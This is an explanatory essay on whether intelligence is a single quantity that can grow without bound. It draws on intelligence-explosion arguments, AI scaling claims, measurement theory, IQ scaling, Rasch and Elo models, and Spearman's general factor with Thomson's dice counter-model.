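# Whether Intelligence Is a Single Quantity That Can Increase Without Bound

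## The claim that intelligence is one quantity with no upper limit

Intelligence, broadly defined, is the ability to learn, reason, solve problems and reach goals. People apply the term to humans, other animals and computer programs, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often treat it as a scalar, a single number like a person's height. In this view, every mind has a place on one scale with no upper limit. Mice are low on it, humans are higher, and future machines may be far higher still. People who predict superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence, commonly assume that this view is correct.

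The picture joins four claims:

- Intelligence is one thing, and the word is not a common name for several abilities.
- It comes in amounts, so one mind can have more of it than another.
- Every kind of mind has some amount of it, so a crow, a lawyer and a chess program all belong on the same scale.
- There is no maximum amount.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Being a prime number is a single property, but it has no degrees, since 7 is not more prime than 5. Chess ratings have degrees, but they rank only chess players. Probability applies to events of every kind, but it cannot exceed 1. A person who rejects the claim that intelligence is one thing can still accept the rest, because memory and arithmetic could be separate abilities that each come in amounts, exist in every mind and have no limit.

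### Good, Yudkowsky and Altman

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known early statement of this claim. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

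Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine compares machines and humans activity by activity, so it doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. The comparison could be written as two ability profiles, which are lists of a system's scores on separate tasks or abilities, such as 90 for proving theorems, 70 for writing poems and 85 for designing machines. A machine that scores far above every human on every item is ultraintelligent in Good's sense, even if nobody knows how to combine the scores. Good treats intelligence as a single quantity only when he concludes that human intelligence "would be left far behind". The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks Good's claim is most natural if there is an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that also fits machines, though he allows that the argument may work without one.

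In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, says that in everyday life people picture intelligence as a scale running from the village idiot to Einstein. He draws a longer line instead, with mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the last two almost touching. His reason is that Einstein and the village idiot have nearly the same brain design, with the same major parts, while a chimpanzee's differs much more. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

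Neither man questioned the line, but they disagreed about the spacing of points along it. That dispute has an answer only if distances along the line mean something. Yudkowsky's distances are between brain designs, and these need not match differences in ability. A small change in design might make a large difference to doing physics and none to finding food. The line also gives less support to the idea of a limitless scale than its rightward arrow suggests. Yudkowsky fills the far right with planet-sized brains and godlike minds from science fiction, and concedes that this is generalising from fiction. He also refers to an extreme right end, which suggests a limit.

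Yudkowsky's later account, written with Nate Soares, no longer puts intelligence on a single scale. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction has a nearly objective score, the logarithm of the probability that a mind gave to what then happened. The logarithm is used because it rewards honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has an 80% chance. If the score were simply the probability given to the true outcome, announcing 100% would earn 0.8 on average, while announcing 80% would earn only 0.68. With the logarithm, announcing 80% earns the best average score. Steering, which means bringing about outcomes, can't be scored until someone names the goal. If Alice hates pineapple and Bob loves it, the same pineapple pizza is a failure by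 Alice's goals and a success by Bob's. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some steering skill is general, as driving is the same skill wherever the driver wants to go.

Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, came closest to a formula when he wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the intelligence of an AI model "roughly equals the log of the resources used ...", chiefly data and computing power. With logarithms to base 10, a model that took 1,000 units of resources scores 3 and one that took 10,000 scores 4. Each further point takes ten times the resources of the one before, but Altman adds that one can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and keep gaining. This makes intelligence a single quantity with no maximum, at least for AI models. It is not obvious where mice or people would fall on this scale, and Altman names no test that would measure it. The scaling laws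 behind the statement describe how a model's prediction error falls as resources grow, and treating lower error as greater intelligence is a further assumption.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has since taken that step openly. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. He proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Its logarithm is the average penalty under the logarithmic rule just described. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, tested on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used these figures to calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a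 year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times as fast.

Perplexity shows a clear trend, but it is a poor guide to what models can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after the prediction stage. Two models can therefore have about the same perplexity and very different abilities. Perplexity also depends on how a developer splits text into pieces, which makes it hard to compare models from different companies. The best possible perplexity is 1, which a model would score only if it gave probability 1 to each piece of text that actually came next.

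### Kelly's objections

The most widely read attack on the idea of a superhuman AI is *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, published on The Technium. Kelly lists five assumptions behind the fear of such an AI and argues against each.

| Assumption | Kelly's reply |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than humans, at an exponential rate | Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
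| Engineers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like the human one | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain any copy of human thinking in another material |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite |
| A superintelligence could solve most human problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

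Kelly argues against a single dimension of intelligence by asking the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. He says no measurement produces such a ranking. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is unintelligent in other ways. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Squirrels, humans and calculators each have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel have since raised a related objection to what they call linear models of intelligence.

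The examples count against a single ranking, but they do not make "smarter than humans" meaningless. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, answers with a parody paper that "proves" no machine can be larger than a human, since size might mean height, weight or volume. The parody works because an airliner is larger than a human on all three measures. It helps less with mixed cases, such as a python that is longer than a man but lighter, and present AI systems are mixed cases. The post accepts this, and even accepts that chimpanzees may beat humans at a few things, but argues that such exceptions stop mattering once one side can reshape the world and the other cannot. That may well be right, but it is an argument about power rather than intelligence.

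Kelly's case for a limit is weaker. He reasons that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so reason probably is too, and then asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. But physicists do not know whether space is finite. And if arithmetic is one dimension of intelligence, humans are not at the top of it, because calculators are better at it. Arithmetic is no longer the only such case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, mentions an AI-built proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Even if a finite limit exists, it could be very far above any human.

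### Three views of what intelligence is

Three views underlie these disputes. The first is that intelligence is a scalar, a single underlying capacity that affects performance on many tasks. Kelly holds that intelligence is a bundle of abilities, so a profile of those abilities describes it fully and any total is just a convenience. Others hold that an ability has no value until one specifies where the system will use it.

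This last view requires two definitions. An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes. An environment is anything that an agent acts in and that gives the agent observations and rewards. For a chess program, the environment is the game and the opponent. The program observes the board, its action is a move, and its reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

Desert ants are the standard example of intelligence that depends on its environment. After searching bare ground for food, an ant works out a straight path home from the distances and directions it has travelled. The same method would do badly in a forest, which has many obstacles and landmarks. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) uses this example to contrast two views. Intelligence realists think intelligence is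 a single, universal capacity that can be measured in all systems. Pluralists think it consists of diverse capacities that depend on context and have no common measure. Pluralism includes both the bundle view and the environment-relative view.

A realist can reply that ants and humans use different means to solve the same abstract problem of finding a good path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that it is the same problem only in the analyst's description, and that ants merely follow chemical gradients. That account fits the desert ant poorly, since biologists are interested in it because it keeps track of distance and direction. Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism has another problem. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

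Realists can also take the dependence on environments into account by averaging over them. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ · V_μ^π

Here V_μ^π is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and w_μ is the weight of that environment. The sum runs over all computable environments. Something is computable if a program can work it out in a finite number of steps. For example, a program can work out whether any given number is prime, but no single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

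Simpler environments get more weight, with simplicity measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A million digits that repeat 01 have low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. The weights turn a huge profile into one number, and a pluralist will question who chose them.

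Researchers seldom say whether they are realists or pluralists about intelligence, so Oldenburg and colleagues infer it from how they work. They take averaging a model's scores across law, medicine and mathematics as a sign of realism, and refusing to average as a sign of pluralism. They contrast a 2023 paper by Bubeck and colleagues with a 2021 essay by Melanie Mitchell. Bubeck and colleagues saw GPT-4's competence across many fields as an early form of general intelligence. Mitchell warned against mistaking narrow successes for first steps towards a general goal, which she likened, in a borrowed comparison, to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

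This is an interpretation of selected texts, not a survey, so it cannot show how many researchers hold each view. A team may also report an average merely because readers want one. The paper allows for mixed views. A researcher may believe in one universal process but test abilities separately for lack of a better method, and a realist can believe in a best possible way of turning computing power into performance without believing that all systems can be ranked in a single order.

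### A maximum, a bound and growth without end

"There is always room for a smarter machine" can mean two things, and only one of them conflicts with an upper bound (a value that no score can exceed).

Noughts and crosses has no such room. A player who makes no mistakes never loses, and a child can learn to play that well, so players can reach the maximum. A series of machines could instead have scores of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. Each machine would beat the one before it and none would be the best, but no score would reach 1. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on also have no best, but they eventually pass any bound. A proof that every machine has a superior therefore doesn't establish whether the scale has a ceiling, and Good's chain of ever better designers could follow either series.

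Under Altman's logarithmic formula, intelligence increases without limit, though very slowly, if resources do. But if the resources within anyone's reach are finite, there is a limit to the scores that real machines can obtain.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes the possible shapes of growth with equations in which A is a system's capability and Ȧ is the speed at which it grows. If Ȧ = kA, growth is exponential, so capability eventually exceeds any bound but is finite at every moment. If Ȧ = kA − kA²/K, growth is nearly exponential at first, then slows as capability approaches the ceiling K without reaching it. If Ȧ = kA^r with r above 1, capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord adds a case that earlier models overlooked, Ȧ = A log A, in which capability grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every moment.

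While A is small compared with K, the exponential curve and the one with a ceiling are almost impossible to tell apart, so rapid progress now is no evidence that there is no ceiling. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model of world population that fitted the past and implied an infinite number of people by 2026, whereas the United Nations projection he cites levels off at about 11 billion. He is just as wary of a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes such infinities literally. Defenders of these models need the curve to fit only over a long stretch. Ord also observes that many recent models avoid the "extremely thorny issues of how to measure intelligence" by letting A stand for computational efficiency. In those models, the amount of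 machine labour explodes, rather than intelligence.

One can believe that intelligence lies on a single scale and also that the scale has a top. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, describe a "continuum of machine intelligence" that ends at universal AI, a theoretical ideal. The best-known form of universal AI is AIXI, an agent that no computer can run. They expect that machines may go far beyond humans along this continuum, and add that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

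## What it takes for an attribute to be a quantity

Ranking minds by intelligence does not show how far apart they are. Claims that a machine is far more intelligent than a person, or that machines could improve without limit, require intelligence to have distances as well as an order, as length and mass do. Assigning numbers to people or machines cannot show that intelligence has such distances, because anyone can assign numbers to anything, as football clubs do with shirts.

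### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation is measurable. Its members debated for seven years and never agreed. One of them held that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless without an explanation of what it meant to add sensations. The committee's test case was a loudness scale that the American psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped build. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied by defining measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. He then sorted scales by how much one can change the numerals without losing the information they represent.

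| Scale | Changes that leave it intact | Example | A statement it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Mohs hardness | Diamond is harder than corundum |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | The rise from 10° to 20° equals the rise from 20° to 30° |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | This rod is twice as long as that one |

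A statement about measurements is meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted change of scale. Temperatures of 10°C and 20°C are 50°F and 68°F, so the second number is double the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, and "twice as warm" is meaningless on either scale.

The Mohs scale ranks ten minerals by which scratches which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. A table in *Hard headedness* (2014) lists these numbers beside those of a second hardness scale, on which talc is 1, quartz 100, corundum 400 and diamond 1,500. The six Mohs steps from talc to quartz cover 99 units on the second scale, while the single step from corundum to diamond covers 1,100. Averaging Mohs numbers can also give the wrong order. Fluorite (4) and diamond (10) average 7 on the Mohs scale, which is less than the average of 8 for two pieces of topaz. On the second scale, the fluorite and diamond average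 about 760 and the topaz 200.

Stevens classed scales of intelligence as ordinal. He thought they were attempts to approximate interval scales, and that psychologists had no need to define zero intelligence. He also tolerated averaging ordinal scores because it often leads to useful results. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject his scheme as a rulebook for data analysis. But that dispute is about which calculations are worth doing. It doesn't justify a statement like "twice as intelligent" if relabeling the scale makes the statement false.

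### Michell's two tasks

Under Stevens's definition, almost any consistent way of assigning numbers counts as measurement. The psychologist Joel Michell thinks this let his profession skip a step. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) separates two tasks. The scientific task is to find out whether an attribute is a quantity. The instrumental task, which should come second, is to build a procedure that measures it.

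For Michell, a quantity is an attribute with additive structure. If two lengths differ, the longer one consists of the shorter plus some third length, and the order of adding the parts doesn't matter. The German mathematician Otto Hölder proved in 1901, from conditions of this kind, that any magnitude of a quantity is some real number times any other. That is why a table can be 2.4 times as long as a ruler. A given attribute may not meet these conditions, so somebody has to test whether it does. Length is easy to test by laying two rods end to end against a third, swapping the two, and checking whether they still match it.

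Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation in 1860, didn't run such a test. He took the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can notice as one unit of sensation, and counted units. Michell shows what a test would have looked like. Suppose a listener judges the gap in loudness between tones A and B equal to the gap between D and E, and the gap between B and C equal to the gap between E and F. If gaps in loudness add up, the listener must also judge the gap from A to C equal to the gap from D to F, which a real listener might not do. When Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a general ability contributes to every mental test, he likewise checked how many abilities his data required, but not whether any of them was a quantity.

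Michell looked through 44 psychology books that defined measurement. Of these, 39 used some version of Stevens's formula, and none came close to the definition in physics, where measuring something means finding its ratio to a unit. He calls the result "methodological thought disorder". More than a decade later, in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) still complained that standard training in mental testing left out the theory of measurement.

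Michell argues that psychologists assumed intelligence has additive structure, not that the assumption is false. He accepts that a test can usefully predict who will do well on a training course. That is a good reason to use the test, but it isn't evidence that the scores measure amounts of anything.

### IQ and Thurstone's zero

The first intelligence quotients were quotients. A tester divided a child's mental age by the child's age in years and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old scored 120. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone considered mental age a failure. In *The Mental Age Concept*, he pointed out that testers used two definitions of it, which can give different ages. Mental age could be the age at which a given performance is average, or the average age of the people who perform that way. In any case, 12/10 is a ratio of ages and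 does not measure the ratio of two intelligences.

A modern IQ states how far a person stands from the average of a comparison group, usually people of the same age:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − group average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread. Someone two standard deviations above the average has an IQ of 130, ahead of about 98% of the group. The average of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are conventions. If a publisher chose 500 and 100 instead, an IQ of 130 would become 700 and an IQ of 65 would become about 267, so the first score would no longer be twice the second. An IQ of 0 means 6.7 standard deviations below the average, not an absence of intelligence. If everyone in the group improved by the same amount, nobody's IQ would change. Benjamin Wright, an advocate of a different kind of scale, complained in *Sample-free Test Calibration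 and Person Measurement* that his measured ability depended on "the company I kept".

Differences between IQs are not much safer to interpret than their ratios. Test publishers commonly convert ranks into scores that follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so the size of each step between scores depends on the publisher's choice of curve.

Thurstone's method in *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests* assumes that intelligence follows a normal curve at each age, and uses test questions as fixed points for comparing ages. A question that half of a group gets right is at the group's average. One that 84% get right is one standard deviation below the average, and one that only 2% get right is about two above. In an invented example, half of eight-year-olds and 84% of ten-year-olds get question A right, while 2% of eight-year-olds and half of ten-year-olds get question B right.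 The distance from A to B is then two standard deviations for the younger group but only one for the older. So the standard deviation for ten-year-olds is twice that for eight-year-olds, and their average is two of the younger group's standard deviations higher.

Spread does change with age, as Thurstone set out to show in *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, so it can't serve as a fixed unit. In *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement* (1928), he plotted the spread at each age against the average, found a nearly straight line, and extended it down to the point where the spread would vanish. He proposed that this point was zero intelligence. In the invented example, the spread vanishes two units below the eight-year-olds' average. The average eight-year-old is then two units above zero and the average ten-year-old four, so the average ten-year-old would be twice as intelligent.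 With real data, the zero fell at about birth or shortly before.

The attempt treats zero spread as zero ability, but one doesn't have to mean the other. Identical pocket calculators show no variation, and every one of them can do arithmetic. The straight line also depends on the assumption that the curves are normal. If someone stretches the scale at one end, the line bends and the zero moves.

### Rasch scaling, Elo ratings and conjoint measurement

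The scale that Wright wanted comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In his model, a person's chance of success at a task depends only on the person's ability θ minus the task's difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The chance is about 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and about 88% if it is two units higher. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and their natural logarithm is ability minus difficulty (θ − b).

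The model makes predictions that can fail. If Ann solves an easy kind of puzzle 90% of the time and Ben solves it 75% of the time, her odds of success are 9 to 1 and his are 3 to 1. According to the model, her odds must then be three times his on every kind of puzzle. If Ann solves a harder kind half the time, Ben should solve it 25% of the time. If he solves it 40% of the time, no pair of abilities fits both results.

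Elo ratings in chess use the same curve, but with a different unit and with the opponent's rating in place of the difficulty. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 120 points means about 2 to 1. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, the player's strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate, so their strength has grown exponentially. Both descriptions fit the same games, and Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is the natural one.

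Conjoint measurement, a theory that R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, addresses whether the additions in such a model correspond to anything real. It tests for additive structure in attributes that can't be combined physically, as lengths can by laying objects end to end. The theory applies when two attributes jointly produce an outcome that can be ranked. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, give the example of mass and velocity, which produce momentum. For intelligence, the two attributes could be a person's ability and a task's easiness.

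Suppose that Ann does at least as well on task Y as Ben does on task X, and that Ben does at least as well on task Z as Cal does on task Y. If performance depends on a sum of ability and easiness, then

Ann + Y ≥ Ben + X  
Ben + Z ≥ Cal + Y

Adding the two lines and cancelling Ben and Y, which appear on both sides, leaves Ann + Z ≥ Cal + X, so Ann must do at least as well on Z as Cal does on X. This requirement is derived from rankings alone, and real people could violate it. If an attribute passes this test and a few related ones, it can be measured on at least an interval scale. Michell considers such tests decisive and regrets that psychologists have run so few of them.

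Success rates that followed the Rasch formula exactly would pass the test for additivity. A good fit to the model is some evidence that ability is a quantity, as some psychologists conclude. But researchers estimate success rates from a limited number of answers, and they test additivity together with other assumptions, such as that only one ability is at work. Test builders also tend to throw out questions that don't fit, which makes a good fit among the remaining ones weaker evidence. A scale built from one set of puzzles and one population may not apply to other tasks or other kinds of mind.

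Even a perfect fit does not determine whether a scale should be multiplicative or additive, as with the earlier choice between strength and Elo. Momentum is mass times velocity, but its logarithm is the logarithm of mass plus the logarithm of velocity, so the same ordering of outcomes supports both scales.

It is also odd that the Rasch model derives the distances between people from their unreliability, meaning how often they fail easy questions or pass hard ones. If people never slipped or guessed, each would pass every question up to some difficulty and fail every harder one, and their answers would give only an order. Using unreliability this way makes sense in chess, where ratings exist to predict upsets, but it is much less clear that the frequency of slips shows how far apart two minds are.

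### Stretching a ceiling to infinity

Consider a system whose success rate on one kind of task rises from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9% and 99.99%.

| Success rate | Odds | Log-odds | Lead over the task in Elo points | Average number of tries up to the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 382 | 10 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 798 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.91 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 9.21 | 1,600 | 10,000 |

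All the columns describe the same system, but they show different patterns of progress. In the first column, the gains shrink from 9 points to 0.9 and then 0.09, under a ceiling of 100%. The log-odds rise in nearly equal steps of 2.40, 2.31 and 2.30, and can keep rising forever. In the last column, progress is exponential.

Marcus Hutter gives a version of this in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He assigns a perfect chess program intelligence I = 1, and the best program available at time t intelligence t. As t approaches 1, intelligence rises steadily to its maximum. If it is measured by 1/(1 − I) instead, the scores pass 10, 100 and 1,000 and reach infinity at time 1. Hutter doubts that any real explosion would accompany this, and he prefers the original scale, on which a program at t + 0.001 is only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at t. His intuition is sensible, but it assumes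 that the original scale gives the right distances between programs, which is what is in dispute. Hutter also allows that a tiny lead on a bounded scale might decide which of two agents survives.

If I is a success rate, 1/(1 − I) is the last column of the table. Ord makes a similar point with a related measure, the mean time between failures, which can become infinite when a system merely reaches 100% reliability. He extends the warning to the time horizon used by the AI evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of the kind in the test, but could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

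Rescaling can turn an unbounded series of scores into a bounded one, and vice versa. If a score x runs from 0 to infinity, x/(1 + x) rises with it but never reaches 1. Dividing each score by its distance from 1 turns the earlier series of machines' scores, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, into 1, 2, 3 and so on. The machines and their order stay the same. The claim that intelligence can increase without bound therefore has no meaning until somebody justifies a scale.

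Some facts hold on every scale that preserves order. If a best possible player exists, for example, it is the best on all of them. Some changes of scale also don't affect whether there is a bound. Elo ratings grow without bound exactly when strength does, because the logarithm of an unbounded quantity is also unbounded. Converting success rates to log-odds, however, removes the upper bound.

A practical purpose can favour one scale over another. If each success earns a pound, the success rate is the right measure, and going from 99% to 99.9% earns less than a penny more per try. If a job has 100 steps and one failure ruins it, the same improvement at each step raises the chance of finishing from about 37% to 90%. But such a purpose justifies only a scale of usefulness for a particular job, and the chance of finishing the job still can't exceed 100%.

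### The comparison with temperature

Temperature also began as a ranking of things as warmer or cooler and ended up with a true zero, so perhaps intelligence is at an earlier stage. The comparison is fair in some respects. Michell stresses that the evidence for treating temperature as a quantity is entirely indirect, since nobody can add two temperatures by putting the bodies together. It would be unreasonable to demand more direct evidence for intelligence.

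Establishing a temperature scale was difficult, however. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water disagree slightly in between, so equal steps on one are not equal steps on the other. Thermometers that use thin gases agree far better. At constant volume, a gas loses about 1/273 of its pressure at 0°C for each degree of cooling, and extending that straight line gives zero pressure at about −273°C for every gas. Lord Kelvin then related temperature to work. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ is the absolute temperature of the hot side and T₂ that of the cold side. An engine whose hot side is twice as hot as its cold side, such as one running between 600 and 300 kelvin, can therefore convert at most half of its heat into work.

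Thurstone's zero of intelligence, like the zero of temperature inferred from gases, comes from extending a straight line beyond the data. But different gases point to the same zero, and the law about engines contains a ratio of two temperatures. No one has shown that vocabulary tests, maze learning and chess all point to the same zero, and no known law contains a ratio of two intelligences. A more basic difference is that even the early ranking of temperatures covered all bodies, because heat flows from the hotter body to the cooler one whatever the two are made of. Kelly's squirrel is better than a human at finding acorns but worse at chess, so the two tasks rank them differently.

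A true zero wouldn't settle every question about limits either. Physicists sometimes use the inverse of absolute temperature, and on that scale absolute zero is infinitely far away. This causes no confusion, because known laws let them make exact predictions with either scale. Researchers could still find laws of that kind for intelligence. But intelligence could also turn out to be like hardness. Scratching a material and denting it test different properties, and engineers still have to say which test a number came from.

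## The general factor in human test scores

Kelly's squirrel example counts against a single ranking of all minds, but there is good evidence for something like a single scale among humans. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have nothing in common. This pattern of positive correlations is called the positive manifold. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1. Scores that rise and fall in perfect step have a correlation of 1, and unrelated scores have a correlation of 0.

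*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between human cognitive tests. Pairs of tests that don't correlate positively are hard to find. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests, and all 55 pairs correlated positively. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, found that even the least typical task in its own collection had an average correlation of 0.18 with the others.

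### Extracting a factor from Spearman's data

For his 1904 paper *General Intelligence*, Spearman collected the examination rankings of boys at a preparatory school, tested how small a difference in pitch they could hear, and obtained a ranking of their musical ability. Four of the rankings correlated as follows.

| | Classics | French | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
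| French | 0.83 | | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | |

Suppose that each score is the sum of a general part, which all four subjects share, and a specific part, which belongs to one subject alone. A subject's loading, λ, is its correlation with the general part. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings. Each loading then follows from three correlations, because the other loadings cancel:

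λ(Classics)² = (0.83 × 0.70) / 0.67 = 0.87

This calculation uses French and mathematics. Replacing mathematics with music gives 0.92, and replacing French with music gives 0.86. The average of the three estimates is 0.88, and its square root, about 0.94, is the loading of classics. The same steps give loadings of 0.87 for French, 0.76 for mathematics and 0.66 for music. Multiplying the loadings in pairs reproduces all six correlations to within 0.015. The factor shared by the four subjects is called the general factor, or g.

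The square of a loading is the share of the variance in a score (how much it differs between people) that g accounts for. This share is 88% for classics and 44% for music, and it averages two-thirds over the four subjects. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests.

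That percentage is largely another way of stating the average correlation. If ten tests all correlate at 0.45 with one another, the weighted sum that captures the most variance must account for (1 + 9 × 0.45)/10, or about 50%, whatever produced the correlations. Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, this sum can be written with a positive weight for every test, so finding it provides no evidence beyond the positive manifold itself.

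A general factor is more informative if one factor is enough to explain the correlations between tests. In that case, certain products of correlations must be equal, since each multiplies the same four loadings. In Spearman's table, classics–French times mathematics–music is 0.42, classics–mathematics times French–music is 0.40, and classics–music times French–mathematics is 0.42. These products are closer than anyone should expect from such data. Spearman's main result for pitch came from only 22 boys, the ones who took music lessons, and by the usual modern formula a correlation of 0.63 in a group that small has a standard error of about 0.13.

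### Rival explanations of the same correlations

Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only because they all depend to some degree on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". A group of functions, however, need not be a single quantity. His evidence for a single function also included a correction for unreliable measurement, which raised the correlation between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination to 1.01 in the village school he studied and 1.04 in the preparatory school. Because a true correlation cannot exceed 1, Spearman averaged these results with those from a second method and took the true correlation to be exactly 1.

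He later suggested that g is a kind of mental energy. Other psychologists, including Arthur Jensen, the American who was g's best-known defender, have looked for its cause in the speed of information processing, working memory or features of the brain. These matter for intelligence, but psychologists do not generally accept any of them as the single cause of g, as van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues note in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006).

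In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to argue that Spearman's cases were consistent with a general ability but also with its absence. A small, similar example uses six dice, each standing for a separate mental element. Someone throws all six for each person, so the elements are independent, and adds dice together to get scores on four tests.

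| Test | Dice that count |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 |
| C | 2, 4, 6 |
| D | 3, 5, 6 |

If four tests are each scored by adding up three dice, and each pair of tests shares one die, then every correlation between tests is 1/3. A single factor with a loading of 0.58 on each test fits these correlations perfectly, and the best weighted sum of the scores accounts for 50% of their variance, as in real test batteries. Yet nothing influences all four tests, because each die counts towards only two.

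Suppose Ann throws 5 on dice 1 and 6, 2 on dice 2 and 5, and 3 on dice 3 and 4. Ben throws 2 on dice 1 and 6, 5 on dice 2 and 5, and 3 on dice 3 and 4. Both score 10 on every test. A psychologist would give them the same g, although they have opposite strengths and weaknesses.

The example works because the tests overlap evenly. If tests A and B shared elements, and so did C and D, but the two pairs shared none with each other, the scores would show two unrelated factors. Thomson explained the even overlap by proposing that the mind contains a great many elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a more or less random sample of them. If one test uses a fraction p of the bonds and another uses a fraction q, their expected correlation is √(pq). Fractions of 64% and 25%, for example, give a correlation of 0.40. Sampling of this kind can produce the pattern Spearman found without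 any single ability.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that a bond that can help with any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson merely cut g into small parts. This is a fair objection to Thomson's random bonds, but it doesn't apply to the dice, none of which helps with every test. Even if bonds are pieces of g, thousands of separate causes are not the single mental energy that Spearman had in mind.

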